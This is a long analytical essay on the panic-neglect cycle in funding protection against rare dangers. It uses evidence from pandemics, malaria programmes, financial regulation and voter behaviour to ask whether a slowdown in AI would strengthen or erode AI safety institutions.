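# Panic and neglect in risk governance: what past lulls suggest about a slowdown in AI

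## The panic-neglect cycle and the question an AI slowdown raises

The panic-neglect cycle is a pattern in how governments and donors fund protection against rare dangers. A scare brings a burst of money and attention, both decline as the scare fades, and the next scare starts the process again. Specialists in infectious disease named the pattern, but it arises wherever a public body must guard against rare events. Between scares, officials may hire, legislate and practise their response, or a finance ministry may decide that the money would do more good elsewhere.

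Since 2023, several governments have created AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and advise on their risks, usually without power to block a release. If AI progress slowed, or seemed to, governments could use the time to make these institutes last, or could decide they no longer needed them. AI regulators are too new to have a long record of quiet periods, so most of the evidence has to come from other fields.

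### The phrase and its source

In November 2016, just after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, the World Bank set up the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, a panel of officials, economists and business figures. Chaired by Peter Sands, a former chief executive of Standard Chartered Bank, the panel was to work out who should pay for pandemic preparedness, such as disease surveillance, laboratories and emergency operations centres. It published its report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), six months later. The report described the world's approach to pandemics as "one of panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily on a serious outbreak, then stop funding preparedness once news coverage fades.

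Sands gave two reasons for the neglect in his preface. People grow complacent as memories of the last outbreak fade, and a preparedness budget is awkward to defend when "the mark of success is that nothing happens". He also insisted that preparedness is a continuing expense. The group therefore wanted donors to concentrate on one-off costs in poorer countries, such as laboratories and specialised training, and wanted the countries themselves to take over the running costs where they could. A laboratory may lose its technicians after a few years of low funding, even though the building remains.

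Soon after COVID-19 appeared, Brookings's *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* credited the phrase "cycles of panic and neglect" to Sands, by then head of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. He arguably made the phrase familiar, but he may not have coined it. Jim Yong Kim, then the World Bank's president, spoke of breaking "the cycle of panic and neglect" in the bank's press release *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017), issued the day the group published. Think Global Health, a health policy publication, later applied the 2017 definition to COVID-19, which followed years of low spending on preparedness and led to huge emergency spending.

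### Four meanings of a lull

A lull is a period in which people believe a danger has receded, whether or not it has. The word can conflate four separate changes.

The hazard itself may fall. Once a disease is eradicated, it makes sense to cut the budget for fighting it. But other hazards stay low only while someone funds their control. Brookings cited 75 resurgences of malaria in 61 countries from the 1930s to the 2000s, which happened mostly because policymakers withdrew money from control programmes once the disease seemed beaten.

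A hazard may also remain unchanged while no event occurs. Microbes kept mutating after the Ebola epidemic ended, and Ebola resurfaced in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the month that Sands's group published its findings.

Attention to a danger may fall whether or not the hazard changes. Funding may also fall, and it does not always follow attention. Think Global Health reported that international aid for malaria and maternal health dipped during COVID-19, when interest in infectious disease was very high.

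These distinctions matter because a cut can fairly be called neglect only if the hazard persists, and from outside, a hazard that has declined looks much like one that has produced no disaster for ten years. With AI, observers also tend to judge the dangers by the abilities of the newest models, so they can mistake a disappointing product launch for good news about risk, even though people keep finding new uses and misuses for existing models.

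### A plateau and a deliberate slowdown

An AI plateau is a slowdown in the growth of AI capabilities that nobody chose. Its causes could be technical or economic, and the expert panel behind Stanford University's AI100 study, which assesses the field every five years, sees both. According to Ana Maria Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), the panel thinks that scaling, the practice of building AI with ever more data and computing power, is running short of new high-quality data and has become too expensive at the leading edge. The panel expects developers to turn to smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning, and does not forecast a standstill.

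In a deliberate slowdown, companies or governments choose to develop AI more slowly. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, M.G. Siegler (2026) thought he saw something like this in August 2026. He compared the leading companies to racing drivers behind a safety car, but noted that no formal agreement bound them. Axios, in *First look* (2026), reported a proposal for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

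Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the developer OpenAI, proposed a narrower plan in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, with lower figures meaning better prediction. Under the plan, developers would agree on a level, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none would pass until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examined a simpler version, in which developers train no model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They judged it worth having but weaker than other ways of setting the pace, partly because a developer could game the measure.

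A plateau takes away the striking advances that keep officials interested, whereas people choose to slow down because they are already alarmed. That alarm may also fade, because once a deliberate slowdown works, months pass without incident, and its defenders face Sands's difficulty of justifying a cost when there is no visible harm to point to. In both cases, what matters is whether anyone uses the time. Pachocki's proposal partly addresses this by lifting the limit only when developers have achieved something, but a pause that ends on a set date would need something added to do the same.

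### Two predictions

One prediction is that a slowdown would give governance time to catch up. Passing laws, recruiting staff and learning to test a new technology all take time, and AI has moved faster. If AI slows while that work continues, the gap narrows. Axios listed governments' lack of time to grapple with policy among the problems that a longer timeline would ease. A 2024 column in the Taipei Times made a similar case about a plateau, suggesting that a flattening curve would give everyone else "some breathing room", though the columnist had in mind businesses trying to get some use out of AI. *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall*, from the Centre for Future Generations, urged policymakers to use a moment of technical transition to fund research into trustworthy AI, including ways of checking a model's written reasoning while it runs.

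The rival prediction is that a slowdown leads to complacency and then defunding. Anton Leicht described the first step in Tech Policy Press' *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear*, where he argued that policymakers feel relief when there are few visible advances and few new kinds of harm. He also expected any plateau to be temporary, because more computing power and more efficient algorithms would eventually revive progress. If he is right on both counts, governments would relax in the years when they could have prepared, and would face the next acceleration with fewer resources than before.

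Both predictions can be true, because a slowdown can give governments more time to prepare while weakening their will to use it. Within about a year of the Ebola epidemic, for example, the World Health Organization had created a programme for health emergencies and a new coalition had formed to fund vaccines against epidemic diseases. But donors' spending on preparedness, which had jumped by 2015, had declined by 2017. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether the bodies that governments create early in a lull can survive the loss of interest later in it.

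The relevant measure is therefore institutional capacity, meaning the staff, money, legal powers, data access and practised routines that a public body can use. The predictions differ on how this capacity changes after a scare.

| Evidence | If a slowdown is a window | If a slowdown breeds complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Funding holds or grows, after inflation, for years after the scare | Funding sinks towards its level before the scare |
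| Staff | Experienced people stay and technical posts fill | Specialists leave and vacancies last |
| Legal powers | Legislators write duties and powers into law | Bills stall and the body depends on ministers' favour or companies' goodwill |
| The next crisis | Officials spot trouble early and follow routines they have practised | Officials improvise, and inquiries find plans that nobody maintained |

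Any budget looks inadequate next to its emergency peak, so it is fairer to compare it with spending before the scare. Spending can fall far below the peak and still settle above its old level, in which case each prediction would be partly right.

Plans are a poor measure of capacity. By May 2017, according to the World Bank, 37 countries had completed an outside assessment of their readiness for epidemics, but only two had used the results to produce costed plans. The working group counted three such plans, from Tanzania, Pakistan and Eritrea. Even real capacity may not produce results. Think Global Health cited research comparing countries' experience of COVID-19, which found no meaningful connection between outcomes and traditional measures of preparedness, including health-care capacity. Trust in government was more closely associated with infections and vaccine uptake. Performance in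 the next crisis is therefore the most informative of the four tests, but also the one that can be applied least often.

### AI in December 2026, and the last lull

No slowdown in measured capabilities is under way as of early December 2026, so any conclusion about a lull is conditional on one arriving. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to the developer Anthropic for 11 weeks. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that AI is already speeding up the company's research. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives their central estimate as about twice the rate of progress of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR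 found most informative. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that its agents' success on research tasks worth two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Ramez Naam disagrees with such measurements in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI copes with much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is widening. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), included a test of judgement in which METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Alarm is still high. Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026),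 quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, on a "reasonable chance" of mass death or the overthrow of the government within six months, a view the magazine called an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes. In the first days of December, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* a new frontier model from OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a second essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on pacing the frontier.

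People recently perceived a slowdown in AI. Late in 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the returns from scaling up pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, had plateaued. Commentators began to say that AI was "hitting a wall", and the talk revived in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 to general disappointment. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* described a growing media consensus that progress had stopped, and disputed it. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that GPT-5 was not much larger than its predecessors and so was never likely to bring a great leap, but warned that policymakers might miss this. The LessWrong post *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* said that Washington was rapidly deciding that AI would not improve much, and blamed people pushing a commercial argument.

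More than a year later, Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads them as showing that the company's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a span of almost three years. Its models still got better, through further training after pretraining and the shift to models that reason at length before answering. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, and Pachocki dates a steep acceleration to 2026. The figures rest on a small set of test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. If the figures are reliable, Sutskever was right about pretraining, at least at OpenAI, but people who took him to mean that AI had stalled were mistaken.

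It is harder to establish whether governments relaxed because of the talk that AI had hit a wall. The commentators were reporting a mood, and most of them were already worried about complacency. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) offers firmer evidence of fading interest, reporting that the G7 governments' statement on AI for prosperity never used the word "safety". But the G7 leaders met in June 2025, before GPT-5 came out, so disappointment with that model cannot explain the omission. A year of such talk was also too short to settle much about its effect on budgets or laws, and changes of government and commercial rivalry could have affected them too.

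Four older cases have longer records. The term "panic-neglect cycle" comes from pandemic preparedness, where budgets and official inquiries can be compared across SARS, Ebola and COVID-19. In nuclear power, the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 were separated by long intervals in which regulators and operators either kept up their reforms or let them weaken. The AI winters, in the mid-1970s and around 1990, when funding for AI research fell sharply, are the nearest precedent for a plateau in the technology itself. Governments have funded planetary defence, the effort to find and deflect asteroids on course for the Earth, for decades, although no asteroid has caused mass casualties in modern times.

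## Theories of why attention to a danger fades, and when institutions outlast it

Economists, political scientists and lawyers have offered several explanations for why public concern fades, and they disagree about what remains afterwards. Some expect agencies founded during a scare to carry on quietly for decades, while others expect opponents to weaken them once voters stop paying attention.

### How a public loses interest

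The best-known account is the "issue-attention cycle", which the economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and down with ecology* (1972). Writing about American domestic problems such as poverty, racism and pollution, Downs argued that the public's sense of crisis follows a regular cycle of interest and boredom more closely than it follows real conditions. The cycle has five stages, which vary in length but almost always come in the same order.

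In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but few other people notice. Conditions are usually worse at this point than when the public does notice. The second stage is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", which often follows dramatic events such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967. People are frightened, yet confident that the government can soon solve the problem. In the third stage they learn what a solution would require, which may include giving something up, because many problems arise from arrangements that benefit millions. Smog, for example, comes partly from cars that people want to drive. Interest declines in the fourth stage, as some people lose heart, others avoid a subject they find threatening, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually in the discovery stage.

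The last, post-problem stage differs from the first because public enthusiasm may have produced new agencies, programmes and policies. Downs claimed that these "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has moved on. Public interest also revives from time to time. A problem that has been through the cycle therefore receives more attention and effort, on average, than one the public never discovered.

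On this account, agencies survive a lull but are short of money. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded in the 1960s for President Johnson's War on Poverty. It still existed in 1972, but with far less funding than it would have needed to reduce poverty decisively. President Nixon began to dismantle the office in 1973, a successor agency took over in 1975, and Congress abolished that agency in 1981. Some of the office's programmes survived in other departments, including Head Start, which provides preschool education for poor children.

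Downs wrote about problems that continually hurt a minority of people, whereas a pandemic or a reactor accident hurts few people in most years and a great many in one. Two traits he associated with the cycle still fit. The risky activity often benefits a majority or a powerful minority, and television has nothing exciting to show between disasters. A deliberate slowdown in AI might reach his third stage unusually fast, since companies and their customers would feel its cost from the start.

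Public support for action on a danger can also outlast attention to it. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern*, a review of a decade of American polls, found that few respondents still named pollution among the country's biggest problems, but that support for environmental protection had lasted. Attention can return, too. The geographer Mike Hulme, in *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?*, lists spikes in Western media coverage of climate change in 1989–1991, 2006–2009, 2015–2016 and 2019–2021. All four coincided with the founding of an international body or with a major climate summit, which suggests that institutions can generate some of the attention they depend on.

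Specialists in global health have offered a more psychological explanation. Price-Smith and Porreca (2016), in *Fear, Apathy, and the Ebola Crisis*, described a "Fear/Apathy Cycle" in which policymakers and the public swing between fearful, often draconian responses to a new disease and long periods of excessive calm. They blamed the cycle in part for the World Health Organization's poor initial response to Ebola. Ashley Fox, a health policy scholar, applied the idea to COVID-19 on the political science blog Duck of Minerva in May 2020. She traced the cycle to two mental shortcuts. One is the availability heuristic, by which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples. The other is probability neglect, which Fox uses to mean overestimating or underestimating the chance of the worst case.

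Price-Smith and Porreca were more pessimistic than Downs about lulls. They thought that people soon forget the lessons of an epidemic and that investments in health infrastructure and staff are "fleeting", leaving little in place when the next disease arrives. But their theory is hard to test, because the mental shortcuts it relies on can explain both overreaction and underreaction. The shortcuts also don't explain why one agency keeps its budget through a quiet decade while another loses it.

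### Why prevention earns so little credit

Fox gives examples of the problem Sands described, that successful prevention leaves nothing to see. SARS killed nearly 800 people after it emerged in 2002, and MERS, a related disease that appeared in 2012, killed a similar number. Both outbreaks stayed small partly because health authorities worked hard to contain them. Fox thinks policymakers may have remembered the small outbreaks, overlooked the containment effort, and expected COVID-19 to stay small too.

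She saw the mistake recur within weeks in the spring of 2020. Optimistic projections had put American deaths at 100,000 to 240,000 even with strict social distancing. When fewer people died than expected, modellers cut one forecast to about 60,000. President Trump and many state governors then suggested that the economy might reopen early, and the modellers raised their forecast to 135,000 to account for looser restrictions. Agencies face the same difficulty when they describe their own work. If officials report success, people conclude that the problem is under control, but if they emphasize the gaps, people may ask what the money achieved.

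The cost of prevention, by contrast, is immediate. Fan, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Financing the Pandemic Cycle*, point to time preference, the tendency of people and governments to value present benefits above future ones, which they consider most acute in countries with urgent needs. They add that preventing pandemics is a global public good, whose benefits cross borders. Each government can therefore hope to benefit from what others spend.

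The benefits of protection may also come under a later government. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of striking in any year and a minister serves for three years. The chance that it strikes during her term is about 14%. If she funds protection, there is about an 86% chance that she leaves office before the disaster strikes, so her rivals can call the spending wasteful and any credit goes to a successor. This reasoning assumes that voters judge ministers by visible results, an assumption researchers can test against elections and household behaviour.

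### What remains after the scare

Some scares produce no new institution. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and which the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's effect on policy depended heavily on whether organised specialists were ready to use it. Earthquake scientists and engineers in the United States had proposals to promote, but no comparable group was promoting proposals on hurricanes. On his account, a lull removes the events that put a danger on the agenda, but specialists can use the time to prepare proposals that the next event may make politically possible.

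Whether an agency outlasts public interest may depend on timing. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) noted that Downs left it unclear whether people discover the cost of solving a problem before or after the government acts. If they discover it afterwards, their enthusiasm has already produced agencies that "will not automatically self-destruct" when interest falls.

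Peters and Hogwood then tested Downs's ideas on 2,071 changes in the structure of the American federal government between March 1933 and July 1982. They sorted these into new organisations, abolitions and "successions", in which a new body replaces an old one. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade. Once founded, organisations were more often replaced than abolished. In commerce, successions rose from 38% of changes in the 1930s, when the New Deal created many agencies, to 76% in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood also compared government activity with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve areas the two peaked in the same decade, and in four others government activity peaked in the decade after public concern. Much institution-building may therefore happen after attention has peaked.

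Their evidence for a lasting gain is weaker than it appears. They reported that activity in five areas was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. But their "1930s" covered under seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve, which inflates the later figures. In transportation, one of the five, the extra years more than account for the rise. Education, another of the five, peaked in the 1970s according to their own table, so there is no later period to compare. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, showed no gain. More fundamentally, a count of reorganisations cannot show whether an agency had the money and people to do its job.

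Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two American political scientists, placed such bursts within the wider theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which long periods of stable policy alternate with short periods of rapid change. Their *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* attributes the stability to negative feedback, in which one group's gains lead its rivals to mobilise and push policy back. In a burst, positive feedback takes over, so that politicians talk about a problem, the public worries more, and politicians then talk about it even more.

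Jones and Baumgartner (2010) argue in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* that institutions founded in a burst of attention often last for decades. Many become what they call policy monopolies, in which a few insiders make policy, protected by rules that keep others out and by an appealing idea, such as progress or economic growth, that few people want to oppose. A monopoly usually breaks when outsiders come to see the policy differently and demand a say. The theory implies that an institution is in much more danger during the next burst of attention, when politicians may replace it, than during the lull.

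An institution that survives may still not protect anyone. Jones and Baumgartner observe that people with a vested interest in a policy are always more active than people with nothing to gain, so an agency can serve the industry it oversees for years while public attention is low. They also note that officials generally base an agency's new budget on the previous year's. If that holds for a safety body, its budget when attention fades matters because later budgets will start from it.

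The British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman gave the classic account of the ratchet, a pattern in which spending falls after a crisis but settles above its earlier level. In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), they examined British public spending from 1890 to 1955 and found that each world war had pushed it to a new, higher level. They called this the displacement effect. In peacetime, spending is limited by the taxes voters will tolerate. War makes people accept higher taxes, and once they are used to paying them, governments find other uses for the money when the fighting ends.

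The displacement effect implies that spending falls during a lull but stays well above its level before the crisis. Peacock and Wiseman, however, were explaining total public expenditure, and much of the money that governments kept after the wars went to civilian purposes. Total spending can therefore stay high while the budget for the original danger shrinks. To find out whether a safety agency kept its higher funding, one has to look at that agency's own accounts.

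### Organised opposition during a lull

John Coffee, a professor at Columbia Law School, thinks agencies and rules weaken in quiet periods because opponents work against them. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) calls the pattern in finance the "Regulatory Sine Curve". After a crash, an angry public demands tough laws and legislators pass them. Once the anger cools, the financial industry lobbies to undo them piece by piece. Coffee traces the cycle back to 1720, when the collapse of the South Sea Company's share price led the British Parliament to restrict the formation of companies.

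Coffee relies on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small, cohesive groups with money outperform large, scattered ones in politics. Banks are a small group, while investors, depositors and taxpayers are a large one. In an earlier article, summarised in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), Coffee argued that reform happens when a major crisis encourages "political entrepreneurs" to bear the cost of organising the larger group. That group then gains political influence for a while.

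The length of the downswing varies widely. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which barred commercial banks from underwriting securities, lasted about half a century before regulators began to loosen it. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, began to weaken within a few years. Regulators drafted rules on bankers' incentive pay but never adopted them, and Congress raised the size at which a bank faces the closest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Coffee suggests that the public after 2008 understood the new rules poorly and had no clear villain in mind, and that bankers could promise easier credit if Congress relaxed the rules.

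Some of the retreat may have been sensible. Coffee concedes that hurried legislators can overregulate and that the $50 billion threshold was probably too low. Roberta Romano, in *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, goes further and blames the act's political origins for the high cost of carrying it out. If she is right, a law written in a panic gives its opponents good arguments for cutting it back once attention fades, and some of those cuts may correct mistakes.

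Coffee contrasts the United States with the European Union, which moved more slowly after 2008 but had seen no similar retreat by 2018. He thinks this is probably because no single party or election controls policy in Brussels, so lobbyists who win over one government have not won over the EU. His comparison covers one crisis and ten years, and he admits that Europe arguably did less, which left less to undo. Still, it suggests that procedures that slow a government's response to a scare may also make that response harder to undo once attention fades.

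### A model of capacity between crises

All of these theories bear on how quickly institutional capacity falls when attention goes, and simple arithmetic shows why the speed matters. Call the share of capacity that a body loses each year, if nobody spends anything on it, the decay rate. Staff leave, equipment ages and people forget routines they no longer practise. Capacity in any year is then

capacity this year = capacity last year × (1 − decay rate) + new spending

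If the decay rate is 20% and a government spends 10 units every year, capacity settles at 50, where the annual loss (20% of 50) equals the new spending. If the government instead spends the same total in bursts of 50 units every fifth year, capacity eventually settles into a repeating pattern. It peaks at 74.4 in the year of the burst and falls by a fifth in each of the next four years, to 30.5. The table shows both patterns and a case with a 50% decay rate.

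| Year of the cycle | Steady spending, 20% decay | Burst, 20% decay | Steady spending, 50% decay | Burst, 50% decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (burst year) | 50 | 74.4 | 20 | 51.6 |
| 2 | 50 | 59.5 | 20 | 25.8 |
| 3 | 50 | 47.6 | 20 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 50 | 38.1 | 20 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 30.5 | 20 | 3.2 |

Steady spending and bursts give the same average capacity over the five years, 50 units at 20% decay and 20 units at 50% decay. If crises struck at random, the government would therefore have the same capacity on average to face them under either pattern. But in a panic-neglect cycle the crisis prompts the next burst, so it always arrives when capacity is lowest. The government then has 30.5 units instead of 50 at 20% decay, and 3.2 instead of 20 at 50% decay. Longer lulls reduce capacity further. If the government spent 100 units every tenth year, again at 20% decay, the low point would be 15.

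The two rates are only illustrations. A body would have a high decay rate if its staff could easily find other jobs or its methods soon went out of date, which matters when choosing a rate for a body that tests AI. The rate may also change over time, since the lobbyists in Coffee's account would raise it during a lull.

The model overstates the benefit of bursts in one respect, because it counts money as capacity from the day a government spends it. An agency that receives five years' funding at once may be unable to find enough trained people. The model also leaves out learning, so bursts may do better than the table suggests. Officials who have managed a real emergency gain skills that drills may not teach, which means a crisis can add to capacity as well as prompt spending.

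The burst pattern also leaves out any ratchet, because spending drops to nothing between crises. If the government instead spends 30 units in the burst year and 5 in each of the next four years, the total is still 50, but the low point rises from 30.5 to 40.2 at 20% decay and from 3.2 to 11.6 at 50% decay.

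## Statistical studies and experiments on behaviour after a danger recedes

The arithmetic of bursts and steady spending assumed that a danger stays constant while protection against it weakens. Malaria fits that assumption unusually well. Where the climate and the mosquitoes suit the parasite, the disease returns to its natural level once people stop spraying houses and treating cases. Researchers can therefore see what happens when a government controls the disease and then cuts back. Other researchers have used election results, insurance records and experiments to study whether voters and households also relax.

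### Malaria programmes after success

The 75 malaria resurgences in 61 countries that Brookings cited come from *Malaria resurgence*, a systematic review by Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012). They defined a resurgence as a rising trend, lasting more than one year or season, in a place where control measures had already reduced the disease. They screened 927 records and used 208 reports. Two reviewers sorted every cause the reports suggested into three groups, and a resurgence could have causes in more than one.

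In 68 of the 75 cases (91%), at least one report cited a weakened control programme as a cause. Reports also cited conditions that helped malaria spread, such as migration or new irrigation, in 44 cases (59%), and technical problems, mainly resistance to insecticides or drugs, in 24 (32%). Programmes most often weakened because they lacked money or other resources, which was the reason in more than half of the 68 cases (39 according to Cohen and colleagues' abstract, 37 according to the body of the paper).

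The 91% includes many cases that were not neglect. War or natural disaster disrupted the programme in 17 cases, and sometimes a donor's commitment ran out. In Thailand and Swaziland, however, success seems to have led to the funding cuts. Donors phased out their aid to Thailand's programme in 1970, the year after the share of blood tests that found malaria had fallen to 1.7%. Within six years the share had risen to 8.0%. In Swaziland, malaria became so rare in the 1950s that people no longer saw it as a public health problem. Funding fell, the programme's staff shrank from 36 to seven by the end of the 1960s, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed.

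Cohen and colleagues describe similar reversals elsewhere, though the measures differ too much for comparison between places.

| Place | What changed | Malaria before | Malaria afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | American supplies of the insecticide DDT ended, leaving a shortfall of over 30% in 1965–66 | About 100,000 cases in 1965 | 6 million cases in 1976 |
| Sri Lanka | The programme stopped spraying in 1964, when eradication seemed near | 150 cases in 1964 | 538,000 cases in 1969 |
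| Zanzibar | The president suspended spraying because he believed that Africans were "malaria-proof" | Under 5% of people infected in 1967 | 54% infected on the main island by 1973 |
| Garki, Nigeria | A pilot project ended | Under 5% infected | About 50% infected |

Of these cases, Garki is the most informative about whether stopping control causes malaria to return. Most cuts were responses to events, such as a war or a change of government, that could have affected malaria in other ways. Pilot projects like Garki ended on schedule, which makes them closer to experiments. After another pilot, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania, ended in 1959, malaria returned to its old level within three years. There is good evidence that malaria returns when control ends, but weaker evidence that success leads governments and donors to stop control, because the reasons for cuts were often unclear.

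Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that only 45 of the 273 causes suggested in the reports were backed by in-depth analysis, and that the rest were assertions. Weakened programmes accounted for 27 of those 45 (60%), which still supports the main finding, but with much less evidence. Cohen and colleagues also suspected that people who worked for national programmes might be reluctant to blame those programmes.

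The review cannot show how often a cut leads to a resurgence, because it collected only resurgences. A programme that lost half its staff without ill effect would not appear. The review found later resurgences in only four of 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria, which suggests that a lull need not end badly. However, nobody counted how many of the other 46 had cut their spending, and economic development may have made malaria less able to spread in some of those countries. *Relegating malaria resurgences to history* (Newman, 2012), a commentary on the review, pointed to Malaysia, Thailand and Viet Nam, which had greatly reduced malaria since the early 1990s by keeping up prevention. All three also appear in the review's list of resurgences, so a country that lets its programme lapse once may manage better the next time.

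### Two local budgets in China

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from failure to success on malaria elimination in the Huai River*, tracked funding and staffing during a lull in malaria in two parts of the Huai River Basin in central China. By 1987, most of the basin had fewer than one case per 10,000 people. Malaria came back in 2003, and at its peak in 2006 the basin had 62% of China's cases.

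In Yongcheng City, the local disease control centre's malaria budget averaged 9,820 yuan a year from 1987 to 1991, worth about 46,500 yuan ($6,400) at 2024 prices. From 1992 to 2002 it was zero. Most of the 32 or so people who had worked on malaria left or were replaced. Guoyang County's budget fell from 3,080 to 2,736 yuan a year, a 44% cut after inflation, and the number of staff roughly halved. When malaria returned, doctors had hardly seen a case in ten years. In 2005, patients in Yongcheng waited an average of six days for a diagnosis after falling ill, and one waited 66.

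Yongcheng then allocated 800,000 yuan a year to malaria control from 2007 to 2009, about 1.15 million at 2024 prices. Having no malaria budget for 11 years had saved it roughly 510,000 yuan at the same prices, less than half of what it now spent in one year. The true saving was probably larger, since the old budget can hardly have covered 32 salaries. The old budget, which Liu and colleagues consider limited, also might not have prevented the outbreak.

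Liu and colleagues blame the resurgence mainly on the loss of money, staff and facilities. But both places cut back and both had outbreaks, so without a similar county that kept its budget, they cannot separate the effect of the cuts from other causes, such as cases arriving from elsewhere. Their account is more useful for explaining how neglect happens. Health authorities allocated resources according to the burden of disease, so a programme's success weakened its case for funding. The cuts began 11 years before the resurgence and would have looked like sensible savings for most of that time. The basin has had no locally acquired malaria since the end of 2012, and China's central government now helps to fund surveillance in places that no longer have the disease.

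### Whether voters reward preparedness

Even a government that understands the risk may neglect it if protection wins no votes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters reward protection, using the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared the vote for the president's party in more than 3,000 counties with federal spending there over the previous three years. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency training. Their method allows for national swings and compares each county with itself over time, which means that lasting differences between counties cannot explain the results.

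When disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Only payments to individuals had this effect, not spending on shared needs such as clearing debris. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Federal spending was consistent with these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

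Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness spending. Counties suffered less damage after receiving more preparedness money, and they calculated that each $1 prevented about $7.37 of damage in one election cycle. They put the total benefit at about $15 per dollar, assuming an interest rate of 4% and protection that loses 6% of its value each year. The standard error in their analysis implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the $7.37 estimate. Both figures are also averages over past projects, and an extra dollar would probably go to something less urgent. They based the 6% on an estimate for the physical capital of American manufacturers, but trained staff and practised routines may well lose their value faster than a flood wall.

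The chance that a successor gets the credit does not easily explain voters' indifference, because they were just as indifferent to projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Voters also didn't respond much more strongly to spending in the year before an election. They may not have noticed the preparedness spending, which came to only a dollar or two per person over three years.

Newer studies disagree about how much voters care about disaster prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2025), published in the Journal of Politics, reports strong support for prevention, and for candidates who pursue it, even among the groups most opposed to it. People kept their views when presented with counterarguments, and were willing to accept higher taxes or less relief in exchange for prevention. Election results were consistent with these surveys. But Morvan and Paty (2024),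 in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied French municipalities whose mayors sought re-election between 2008 and 2020, and found that a natural disaster reduced a mayor's chances. Voters gave mayors no credit for prevention plans, even though the plans reduced the damage to municipal budgets.

These results may be compatible. A survey draws people's attention to prevention, whereas voters must have noticed it themselves. *Prevention or relief*, an experimental study of American attitudes, starts from the same uncertainty about whether voters prefer relief or are just more aware of it. Healy and Malhotra offer a hint that awareness matters. Through a programme called Project Impact, the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and worked directly with local leaders and businesses. The Democrats, who then held the White House, did 1.9%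 better in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that other differences between the counties could account for this.

A disaster can make preparedness popular for a time. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, including majorities in counties that would gain little directly. Late that year, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The later figure exaggerates the fall because it counts only the top concern rather than the top two, but that probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

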